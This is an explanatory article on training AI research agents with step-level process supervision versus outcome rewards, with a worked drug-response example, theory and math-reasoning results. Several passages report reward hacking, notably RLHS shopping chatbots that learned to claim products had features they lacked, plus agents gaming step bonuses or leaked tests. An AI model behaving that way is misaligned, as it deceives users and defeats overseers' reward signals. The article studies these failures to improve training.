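# Supervising the research process versus rewarding research outcomes

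## Research decisions, and two ways to give feedback on them

A research agent is an AI system that carries out a research project largely on its own. It is usually a language model with access to tools, and it proposes an experiment, writes and runs the code, reads the result and picks what to do next. Developers can train such an agent to get better at research with two main kinds of feedback. Process supervision is feedback on individual steps, each judged by what the agent could have known when it took that step. An outcome reward depends only on the finished result, such as a test score, a replicated figure or a paper.

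Much of the work on this choice began with math problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on a model's final answers with feedback on its lines of reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and many more human labels. A step in those studies is one line of a worked solution, but a step in research can be an experiment that runs for days, and it may take several more experiments to find out whether it was a good idea.

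Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on either kind of feedback. The system attempts a task many times, each attempt or step receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the system to make whatever received high rewards more likely. The reward can come from a person, an automatic test or another model, and it may not match what the developer wants. Training changes the policy, which is a rule that takes in the situation so far and returns the next action. In Uesato and colleagues' work, the policy is a language model, the situation is the problem plus the steps written so far, and the action is the next step.

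The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives both rewards as formulas. With $q$ for the problem, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the intermediate steps and $a$ for the final answer, they amount to:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n, \quad \text{where } r_i = \text{score}(q, s_1, \dots, s_i)$$

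The outcome reward is 1 or 0 for the whole attempt. The process reward adds up a score for every step, and each score $r_i$ depends only on the problem and the steps up to $s_i$. Outcome rewards are easy to collect when an automatic check exists, but they don't show which step caused the success or failure. Process rewards are denser, but they take more work to collect, and a badly specified one is easier to game.

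### Decisions and execution

A research decision is a choice that directs a project, such as which experiment to run next, which check to make, or whether to stop. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 types and defines a research decision more strictly, as a recurring commitment that meets three conditions. It can be posed as a question about the current state of the project, the answer has a fixed form (such as yes or no, or one of four candidate experiments), and there is a defensible right answer to score against. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because two good researchers can disagree about the next experiment, with no established answer to settle it.

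Everything done to carry out the choice is execution. Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, built this division into their agent. One part reads the project's records and either ends the project or writes a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success. Another part, the executor, carries out the order with as many experiments, tool calls and revisions as it needs. However long this takes, the whole investigation counts as the consequence of one decision. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, make a similar distinction in the saved code changes of human projects. A change to one component, an edit to the training script and a new plot of the results may together make up one decision to study an alternative to that component. Typo corrections and software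 updates generally do not count as decisions.

In practice, research decisions can't always be cleanly separated from their implementation. All 12 researchers in the study behind *Atlas* (2026) had trouble reconstructing what their agents had chosen and why. One had confirmed that the agent followed the intended plan, but later found an implementation error that affected the result. A supervisor who labels only the decisions would miss that error too.

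### One project, four decisions

Consider an invented project in which an agent has to predict from a blood sample whether a patient will respond to a drug. The agent has data on the activity of 10,000 genes in each of 400 patients, half of whom responded. It trains models on 200 of the patients, validates them on the other 200, and is limited to 20 runs. The developer then tests its final model on 400 new patients. The reward is 1 if the model's accuracy is above 65%, the accuracy of the clinic's current rule, and 0 otherwise. In training, an agent would attempt such a project many times. The two attempts below, one careful and one hasty, are identical for the first two decisions.

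**Choosing between two experiments.** The agent could use 12 runs to tune a large neural network on all 10,000 genes, or one run to try a simple model that uses only the ten genes that best separate the responders from the rest. It picks the simple model. An expert can approve of this choice before seeing the result, because the run uses a twentieth of the budget and helps to show whether the data hold enough signal to justify the network. The outcome reward gives no information about this choice until the project is over, and then only as part of one number for everything the agent did.

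**Running a sanity check.** The simple model scores 78% on the validation patients, which looks too good, so the agent runs a sanity check. This is a test for hidden errors in which the researcher knows in advance what the result should be if the method works. The agent shuffles the labels so that they have no real relationship to any gene, then repeats the whole procedure. Accuracy should fall to chance, 50%, but it only falls to 70%.

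*PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who do not program, recommends this test when scores are higher than expected. A result well above chance may point to a mistake in the training or evaluation procedure, or to data leakage, where the model has access to information it should not have. In this project the agent had chosen its ten genes by looking at all 400 patients, including the ones it later validated on. Once it chooses genes from the training patients alone, the shuffled score drops to about 50% and the real score to 64%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) advises rerunning the entire analysis, including feature selection, after the shuffle. If the agent had shuffled the labels only after picking its genes, the score would have fallen to chance and the leak would have stayed hidden. The guide also warns that no single check of this kind is conclusive.

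An expert would rate the check highly, and would have done so even if it had found nothing. The check uses up runs and doesn't directly improve the final score. It helps only through later decisions, because the agent now knows that it has a 64% model and keeps working.

**Reading an ambiguous result.** The agent tries another way of rescaling the gene measurements, and validation accuracy rises from 64% to 66%, a difference of four patients out of 200. With that many patients, the score varies by about three points from one random split to the next by chance alone. In the careful attempt, the agent repeats the comparison on five fresh splits and finds an average gain of 0.2 points. In the hasty attempt, it accepts the 66% as an improvement and moves on.

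The expert approves of the repeats and marks down the hasty reading, whatever comes of it later. *AutoScientists* (2026) turns this judgement into a rule for teams of agents. They accept a gain larger than the measured noise at once, but accept a gain within the noise only if a rerun with a new random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices) confirms it. The rule is needed because every later experiment builds on the current best version, so one false improvement corrupts all the comparisons after it. On one benchmark in *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), where agents had no such rule, rerunning an unchanged configuration shifted the result by more than most deliberate changes did, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a false improvement.

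**Abandoning or continuing.** In the careful attempt, the agent drops the rescaling and spends its last five runs on the patients' medical records. In the hasty one, it keeps the rescaling and adds more changes to it. An expert would back the careful choice, perhaps after asking whether five repeats were enough to reveal a worthwhile gain. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a negative result is interpretable only if the experiment could have detected the effect. If five repeats were too few, the result is inconclusive, and the reason to drop the rescaling is the limited budget.

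Then the developer runs the final test on 400 new patients. The careful attempt classifies 256 of them correctly, or 64%, and earns a reward of 0. The hasty attempt classifies 264 correctly, or 66%, and earns 1. Suppose the rescaling does nothing and the eight-patient difference is luck. The agent has then earned 0 after a sound decision to abandon a line of research and 1 after a careless reading of a noisy result, so training on these rewards will make it a little more careless. The first two decisions were the same in both attempts, but they earned 0 once and 1 once.

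*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in agents that search for answers to factual questions, where training on the final answer penalises a good query in a failed attempt and rewards a wasted one in a lucky attempt. Two attempts are far too few to average out the luck, but over thousands it does average out, and if careless readings do lead to worse models, the average reward will come to reflect that.

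### Foresight and hindsight

The expert in the example judged in foresight, from what the agent could know at the time, while the final test is a judgement in hindsight. People find it hard to keep the two apart. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told 20 students the relevant odds and asked them to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The same decision was rated 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found that the outcome had a large effect on ratings. The effect held even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

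An expert who knows how a project ended is no longer judging a decision only on what was known when it was made. Labellers doing process supervision would therefore need a record that stops at the decision.

Outcomes are still evidence, and Baron and Hershey describe when it is right to use them. One case is when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. Another is a series of similar decisions, where each result gives information about the odds for the next. Reinforcement learning on outcomes relies on the second use, so it needs many attempts.

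Foresight also has weaknesses. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will be, and deliberately keeps the action's actual consequences out of that estimate. This removes the agent's incentive to inflate its reward through multi-step schemes, but it also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

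An agent can also influence a foresight judgement. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. Ratings rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell, because the chatbots learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When the simulated customers gave ratings only after seeing how the purchase turned out, the real value rose as well. A research agent that writes its own justification for the next experiment could mislead the expert who reads it in a similar way.

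### Four training signals

The choice between process and outcome is easier to understand as two scales, one for who judges the research and one for when they judge it. Developers mostly use four feedback signals.

| Training signal | Who or what judges | When |
|---|---|---|
| Expert process labels | A person who scores each step, or a model trained on such scores | At the step, before its results arrive |
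| Imitation of recorded trajectories | The researchers who made the original choices | At the original decision |
| Outcome-derived step credit | A calculation from later results | After later results, then assigned back to the step |
| Outcome reward | A test or grader applied to the finished work | At the end |

A process label is a judgement of a single step. Lightman and colleagues had people mark each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for lines that were subtly misleading, or that were technically valid but poor suggestions. Many steps in research fall into that neutral class.

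Imitation trains a model, without any scoring, to reproduce the decisions in trajectories, which are ordered records of a project's decisions, actions and observations. Uesato and colleagues count imitation as process-based when the model copies whole worked solutions, since it then learns the steps as well as the answer. Because the records contain mistakes, Gong and colleagues mark whether each decision survived to the end of the project, was replaced by a later one, or disappeared without being replaced.

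Outcome-derived step credit is unusual because it scores single steps without using anyone's judgement of them. Surio and colleagues go back to a decision, swap in a different choice, replay the rest with the same random draws and compare the outcomes. Samanta and colleagues train a model to forecast how much further improvement a project will bring, and credit a decision when things turn out better than forecast. The problem of dividing a result among the steps that led to it is called credit assignment. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) distinguishes step signals based on the outcomes of a group of attempts from its own signal, which is based on a judgement of the step itself, and notes that developers can add the two together.

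A score on every step can therefore be given in hindsight, and so can an expert's judgement, as when a reviewer reads a finished paper. In 2022 the research organisation Ought, which favours process supervision, described the field as a spectrum between supervising process and rewarding outcomes, and expected most systems to fall somewhere in the middle. One of its examples is a system that advises on business decisions. At one end, developers train it on actual returns. At the other, it imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand. In between, it imitates human choices but uses a forecast of long-term results to pick among actions that look equally good.

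Hybrids are common mainly because each signal is hard to obtain in some settings. For agents with long tasks, *TRCA* (2026) notes that human step labels require large-scale annotation, automatic labels often require many repeated runs, and methods that look back from completed attempts may depend on successes that are scarce early in training. Combining signals also helps when a model has learned what it can from one of them. Gong and colleagues first trained a model to imitate recorded decisions, saw its suggestions stop improving, and then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for similarity to what the human researchers did next. This reward doesn't depend on any research outcome, since another model judges the similarity and no experiment has to run.

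### Why research is harder to supervise than mathematics exercises

Lightman and colleagues could check final answers automatically, and they paid people to label the steps. Both were possible because a line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, and nothing later changes that. Research decisions are less clear-cut. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whole solutions, rewarding them only for the final verdict, and found that the models also got better at locating the first wrong step. The gains were smaller and less consistent on records of agents using tools than in mathematics. An agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, so there may be no clearly invalid step.

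A final score also does not show where a project went wrong, since two projects can get the same poor score for different reasons. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) divides the research loop into what the agent chooses to pursue, whether it carries that out properly, and how it uses the feedback. It treats these as separate sources of failure that need different improvements.

Results also come late and are few. Samanta and colleagues let their agent work on neural network design for 24 and 48 hours at a time. That is far too slow for training that needs hundreds of complete projects, so they trained it in smaller environments. Even there, the agent learned from a proxy evaluation, an easily computed score available during the work, while a separate final evaluation measured how good the result was. In other fields, the final evaluation may be an experiment on living animals. The score on the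 validation patients in the invented project was also a proxy, and its noise was enough to mislead the hasty agent.

A failed experiment can rule out a hypothesis and save the project weeks, as Samanta and colleagues note, while a promising early gain can lead nowhere. *Scaling Science* (2026) reports a case from materials chemistry. A model trained on past reaction records, including failures, recommended conditions that succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose. The comparison does not isolate how much the failures contributed, but it shows a use for records that are rarely published.

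It is hard to design a reward that gives negative findings the right amount of credit. According to *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), rewarding only positive findings may lead to false progress, but rewarding positive and negative findings equally dilutes the signal. An expert who judges each step can approve of a well-designed experiment that failed, provided the expert can recognise good design before the result is known.

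## What theory says each kind of feedback can teach

In reinforcement learning theory, a research project is a sequential decision process. At each decision, the project is in some state $s$, and the agent picks an action $a$ that moves the project to a new state. This repeats until the agent stops or has made $H$ decisions, the maximum allowed. Samanta and colleagues define the state as the artifact under development (such as a program or a proof), the evidence from earlier investigations, and the remaining budget. The full record soon becomes too long for a language model to read at once, so their agent bases its decisions on a summary.

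### Value and advantage

Take a project that ends in success ($R = 1$) or failure ($R = 0$), and write $\pi$ for the policy that makes the remaining decisions. Then:

$$V^\pi(s) = P(R = 1 \mid s), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = P(R = 1 \mid s, a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The value $V$ of a state is the chance that the project succeeds from there. $Q$ is that chance once the agent has committed to a particular action, and the advantage is $A = Q - V$. In the blood-sample project, suppose that agents facing the suspicious 78% succeed 30% of the time if they run the shuffle check and 25% of the time if they skip it, and that the current policy runs it in half of its attempts. The value is then 27.5%, so running the check has an advantage of +2.5 points and skipping it has an advantage of −2.5 points.

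The advantage of a step is the ideal process label. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that a developer can take the advantage under any policy $\mu$, use it as the only reward, and still end up with the same best policy. The proof rests on a known identity, where $J$ is a policy's average final result:

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

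$J(\mu)$ is a fixed number, so the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest $J$.

Jia and colleagues show that the wrong policy can result from using $Q$ as the label instead, where $Q$ is the chance of success after the step. A project with two decisions illustrates why. The agent first picks a method. An established method succeeds 80% of the time whatever the agent does next. A new method always succeeds if the agent then calibrates it, and always fails otherwise. The labels come from a reference agent that picks each option half the time, so the project starts with a value of 0.65.

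| Route | Chance of success | Sum of $Q$ labels | Sum of advantage labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, then calibrate | 100% | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = 0.35 |
| Established method | 80% | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

The $Q$ labels favour the established method because they count its good prospects twice. The advantage labels give the right answer when summed, but the new method still gets −0.15 at the first decision because the reference agent would fail to calibrate it half the time. An agent that took the best-labelled option at each decision would never try the new method unless the developer re-estimated the labels as the agent improved.

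The correct label for a step depends on who finishes the project. *Rewarding Progress* (2024), which studies this choice in language-model reasoning, calls the policy that finishes the work the "prover" and argues that very weak and very strong provers are both poor for judging steps. A weak one tends to fail wherever it starts, and a strong one succeeds whether or not the step helped. Human experts have a version of the strong prover's problem, since they may approve a plan that they could rescue but the agent could not.

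### Noise in replays, bias in experts

A developer can estimate an advantage by replaying the project many times from the same point and counting the successes. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) uses such replays to score a reasoning step as the success rate after it minus the success rate before it.

The trouble is the number of replays. Suppose a good choice raises the chance of success from 25% to 30%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of projects per option is:

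$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[\,0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.30 \times 0.70\,\right]}{(0.30 - 0.25)^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

One decision therefore takes 2,500 projects, or almost seven years of machine time if each project runs for 24 hours. The number depends heavily on the size of the effect. Detecting a rise from 25% to 50% takes only about 55 projects per option, while halving the gain from 5 points to 2.5 raises the requirement from 1,250 projects per option to about 5,000.

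Replays can also be worth less than they seem. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026), a study of inspection in factories and AI reasoning, shows that if replay outcomes have a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, any number of replays is worth at most $1/\rho$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.05, the limit is 20. Replays that all use the same 400 patients could be correlated. Comparing two options on the same patients helps, because luck that affects both equally cancels out.

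Learning from expert judgment takes far fewer projects than learning from outcomes. If 15 experts each pick the better of two options 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 95% of the time, and no one has to run a project.

Independence between experts matters a great deal. Suppose instead that experts are right 80% of the time on four out of five decisions, but share a mistaken belief about the fifth and are right on it only 30% of the time. Each expert is still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority of 15 is now right only 81% of the time. Adding more experts lowers this slightly, towards 80%, because a larger panel is even more likely to be wrong on the fifth decision. Experts who trained in the same field and read the same papers probably share some mistaken beliefs.

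Choosing between replays and experts therefore means trading noise against bias. Running more replays reduces the noise, but adding experts doesn't reduce a bias they share. In the 25% versus 30% example, a panel that consistently misjudges the gain by five points has about the same average squared error as 159 replays of each option, so replays are the better guide only above that number. A learned value forecast, such as the one Samanta and colleagues train, has less noise than a handful of replays but some bias of its own. Imitation needs no estimate because it copies the recorded choice, though small copying errors can compound over a long project.

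### When outcomes are enough

The figure of 1,250 projects per option applies to studying one decision on its own. Training can pool evidence from many different projects, since a check that helps in one will often help in others. Jia and colleagues ask how much a learner loses in this setting if it sees only each project's total reward, not the reward for each step.

Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ trajectories, all collected independently with one policy. Every step has a true reward that depends only on the state and the action, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. The learner looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible (by least squares), and then trains on them as if someone had supplied them. Write $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for how good a policy $\pi$ looks under the fitted rewards. With probability at least $1 - \delta$:

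$$\left|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\right| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$\lesssim$ omits a constant, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models, which must include the true one. $C$ measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes an action in a given state to how often the data contain that action in that state.

This result is surprising because a fitted model's errors on different steps can cancel. If the model overrates an early step by 0.3 and underrates a later one by 0.3, the total is right and the error in each step doesn't show. A new policy that kept the early step and dropped the later one would then look better than it is. But the errors can't cancel in every project, because different projects pass through the same states. When two routes reach the same state with different accumulated errors, the same continuation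 can't cancel both. Some totals will be wrong, and fitting the model to the data will correct them.

The theorem also shows that the amount of data needed does not have to grow exponentially with the number of decisions, as researchers had expected it would. Suppose a project involves 20 decisions with two options each, and the data come from random choices. Each option appears in half of the projects, so $C$ is 2, but any particular sequence of 20 choices appears about once in a million projects. Jia and colleagues show that the learner needs data on the individual options, not on whole sequences. In this sense, outcome data are no harder to learn from than step data, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

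A polynomial factor can still mean needing much more data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact comparison, in which the number of trajectories needed grows as $H^4$ with outcome labels and $H^3$ with step labels. A project with 20 decisions therefore needs roughly 20 times as many trajectories with outcome labels as with step labels. The paper's hardest case has only two actions and no randomness in what follows them, so the extra trajectories are needed purely because $H$ rewards are combined into one number.

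These results suit research poorly because projects are few and long. With 20 decisions per project, a $C$ of 2, about 1,100 candidate reward models and a 5% chance of failure, Jia and colleagues' bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only after about 16 million projects, ignoring the constant. This is a worst-case bound, and real learners may need far fewer projects, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a few hundred.

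The assumption about shared states is also doubtful. If the state contains the whole research record, two projects almost never share a state after the first few decisions. Jia and colleagues point out that when a language model's state is all the text so far, covering every state means covering every trajectory. A summary of the record could make states comparable again if it keeps everything that affects later success.

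Another assumption is that step rewards add up, but many projects succeed only if every part does. In Emadi's example, a process has 100 steps that are each 99% reliable. On average 99 steps are correct, but all 100 are correct only 37% of the time. Ren and Xie prove that with all-or-nothing outcomes, the number of trajectories (here, projects) a learner may need grows as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of decisions in each. With 20 decisions, their bound is more than 260,000 projects for the learner to get reliably close to the best policy. Nearly every project in the data fails, and a failure doesn't show which of the 20 choices was wrong. If someone labelled each step correctly, about ten projects would probably be enough, because nearly every option would have come up at least once by then.

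Letting the agent gather its own data doesn't remove the problem. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that outcome feedback is again nearly as good as step feedback when coverage is favourable. But it also gives a two-step task where the amount of data needed to learn from outcomes grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward, while the amount needed to learn from step rewards grows only with the square of that number.

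Emadi reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Jia and colleagues by assuming that each later step blurs the signal from earlier ones. If a fraction $\eta$ of the signal survives each step, then $\eta^{k}$ survives $k$ steps. At $\eta = 0.85$, only 4% is left after 20 steps. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage factory process with 10,000 tested items, final tests can assess stages up to about 47 steps back when $\eta$ is 0.85, which excludes the earliest stages. At 0.90 the limit is 72 steps, so final tests can assess every stage. Emadi also shows that a few evenly spaced checkpoints protect best against this loss when every step blurs the signal equally, so supervisors may not need to label every step. Nobody has measured $\eta$ for research, and it probably varies by decision. A data leak can distort every later score, while a poor choice of pilot study may have no detectable effect after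 ten more experiments.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* gives similar conditions for models that learn to judge whole solutions. Rewarding only the final verdict teaches a model about the steps if it can't use a shortcut to guess the verdict, if its verdicts are usually right, and if the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. Research often doesn't meet the last condition, as when the hasty agent got lucky on the blood samples.

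### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A developer can also keep the outcome reward and add expert scores to it. The risk is that the agent learns to collect the scores and neglects the result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

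$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is 0 at the end of the project, the intermediate terms cancel and the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the reward, can make a worse policy look best unless the developer knows more about the environment.

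Klassen's (2016) lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the failure with a bicycle. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a developer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn 1 point in total, so the agent earns more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. If the developer also takes away 3 points for every move back, the bonus becomes a potential difference and the same two moves lose 2 points in total. The same failure occurred in a 1998 experiment, where a simulated cyclist rewarded for heading towards its goal rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

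Expert labels can easily break the condition in the same way. Suppose success is worth 1 and an expert awards 0.05 for each sensible sanity check. Ten extra checks add 0.5, so the agent would accept a drop of up to 50 percentage points in its chance of success to run them. A safer scheme bases the potential on what the project has established, for example 0.05 for each type of error ruled out, so repeating a check adds no reward. It then subtracts the accumulated bonus when the project ends.

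*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses paid at every step can favour long attempts and late stopping, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which attempts the agent prefers. Step rewards can also favour too few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a study of step rewards for language-model reasoning, one scoring rule penalised solutions with more steps, and the model eventually wrote everything as a single step, which left no intermediate steps to supervise.

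The best possible potential $\Phi$ is the value function of the best policy. Klassen notes that this choice would make learning easy, and each step's reward plus bonus would then equal, on average, the step's advantage. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its initial value estimates. Expert advice in this form therefore gives the learner a head start, and enough experience will correct the advice if it is wrong, but a research agent with few projects may never get that much experience.

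Practical training only approximates these conditions. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, rewards the model's rate of correct answers after using a tool minus its rate before. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but the algorithm rescales rewards within groups of attempts, so the paper treats the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee.

Shaping that preserves the best policy also preserves any flaw in the outcome reward. If the final test contains leaked data, the best policy under that test may be to exploit the leak, and potential-based labels won't change that. To prevent this, an expert has to penalise the exploit heavily enough to change which policy is best, which means deliberately breaking the potential-based condition.

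### Decisions that experts can grade in advance

Some research decisions have a right answer that anyone can calculate beforehand. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) recommends ordering the parts of a project by how much information they give per unit of time, and argues that intuitive orders such as easiest first are often counterproductive.

Take a project with two parts that must both succeed. Part A takes 10 days and succeeds with probability 0.9. Part B takes 2 days and succeeds with probability 0.5. If the first part fails, the researcher drops the project and saves the time for the other. The expected number of days is:

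$$\text{A first: } 10 + 0.9 \times 2 = 11.8 \qquad\qquad \text{B first: } 2 + 0.5 \times 10 = 7$$

Starting with B saves 4.8 days on average. The chance of success is 45% in either order, so an outcome reward that counts only success would give both orders the same average score. An expert can mark the right order on the first day.

The same comparison works for any two parts. The researcher should start with the one that has the higher probability of failure per day, $(1-p)/t$, where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time in days. This is 0.25 for B and 0.01 for A. The expert doesn't need accurate probabilities, because B should come first as long as its chance of success is below 98%. The rule assumes that the parts are independent, that the researcher can do them in either order, and that a failure shows only once a part is finished. If a failure can show up at any time during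 the work, the researcher should compare $-\ln(p)/t$ instead, which occasionally changes the order when the two values are close.

A stopping rule follows from the same reasoning. Let $W$ be the number of days of other work that the researcher would give up for a success. With $P$ for the chance of success under the best remaining plan and $T$ for its expected remaining days, the researcher should continue only while:

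$$P \times W > T$$

If B comes first, the project is worth starting when $W$ is above $7/0.45$, or 15.6 days. If A comes first, $W$ must be above 26.2 days. A project worth 20 days is therefore worth starting only if B comes first. Once B has succeeded, the threshold falls to $10/0.9$, or 11.1 days, and the 2 days already spent on B don't enter the calculation.

Giving up is harder to judge when the researcher can retry a failed part. Suppose now that success is worth 30 days and that the researcher can attempt B repeatedly, with each attempt taking 2 days. There is a 50% chance that the approach can work at all, and if it can, each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Once B works, the rest of the project is worth $0.9 \times 30 - 10 = 17$ days, so another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above $2/17$, or 11.8%. The first attempt has a 20% chance. Each failure makes it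 more likely that the approach can't work, so the chance falls to 15% after one failure and 10.6% after two, when the researcher should stop. A supervisor could mark a third attempt as a mistake when the researcher proposes it, even if it later worked.

This label is much more sensitive to the value of success than the label for the order of A and B. If success is worth 40 days instead of 30, the threshold drops to 7.7% and the third attempt becomes the right decision. Two experts who agree on every fact about the project could still disagree about when to stop because they value the result differently.

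## Controlled experiments in mathematics and small test environments

Mathematics is a convenient field for experiments that change only the type of feedback. Attempts take few resources, and a program can check the answers. Experts also agree on whether a sum is right, whereas they can disagree about when to give up on a result if they value it differently.

### Step labels from people

Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They trained one version of a language model to imitate the worked solutions that come with the problems. They gave a second version five worked examples in its prompt, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer.

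The study measured final-answer error, the share of test problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of its correctly answered problems in which human raters find at least one wrong step. Each version of the model wrote 96 solutions per problem and picked one, either by majority vote or with a reward model trained to predict whether a solution's answer is right.

| Training | Way of picking a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
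|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Right answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |

The two versions got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained on answers reached them through faulty reasoning much more often. One of its solutions included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right number of face masks. Training on answers required far less human-written text, at most four tokens (word fragments) per problem compared with hundreds for imitation. The trace error rates are rough estimates. The 19.8% rate is midway between 7.9%, which counts only errors both raters found, and 31.7%, which counts errors either rater found.

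Uesato and colleagues also had people label the model's own steps. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, so every earlier step counted as correct and every later one as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels was slightly better than the reward model trained on final answers at picking among the imitation version's solutions, with 3.5% trace error and 14.1% final-answer error compared with 4.4% and 14.8%. Reinforcement learning with the process reward model led to 3.8% trace error and 12.9% final-answer error, no better than the 3.4% and 12.7% with the reward model trained on final answers.

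The paper's abstract reports a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%. The first figure is from an earlier model by other researchers, and the second is from the version rewarded by the outcome-trained reward model, so the difference does not measure the effect of process feedback.

The outcome-trained reward model seems to have learned to judge steps anyway. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. The result fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that outcomes can be nearly as informative as step rewards, but it may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. The comparison was also not entirely clean, because Uesato and colleagues had so few step labels that they started the process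 reward model from a copy of the outcome-trained one.

Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a set of competition problems. They collected 800,000 labels from people, about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. The reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78% of a representative subset of problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. Both reward models only ranked solutions that another model had written. The study did not train any model to score well on either reward model, and a reward model that ranks ordinary solutions well can still fail once a model learns to exploit its mistakes.

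### Step labels from repeated attempts

*PRO-Step* (2026) describes how two projects from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, replaced human labellers with repeated attempts by a model. The method cuts a solution off after a given step, has the model finish it several times, and scores the step by how often the final answer is correct. If six of eight attempts succeed from the third step but only one of eight succeeds from the fourth, the fourth step is probably wrong. The labels for individual steps are therefore derived from outcomes.

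Labels based on eight attempts to finish the solution from each step are noisy, so they can catch a serious mistake but not a slightly inferior choice. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 short completions, which need little compute for word problems. Labelling a research project with ten decisions would take 80 partial reruns of the project, which would need much more.

Process reward models also seem to be reliable only near the problems they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than general language models simply prompted to criticise each step. *PRO-Step* says most of this work is still on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

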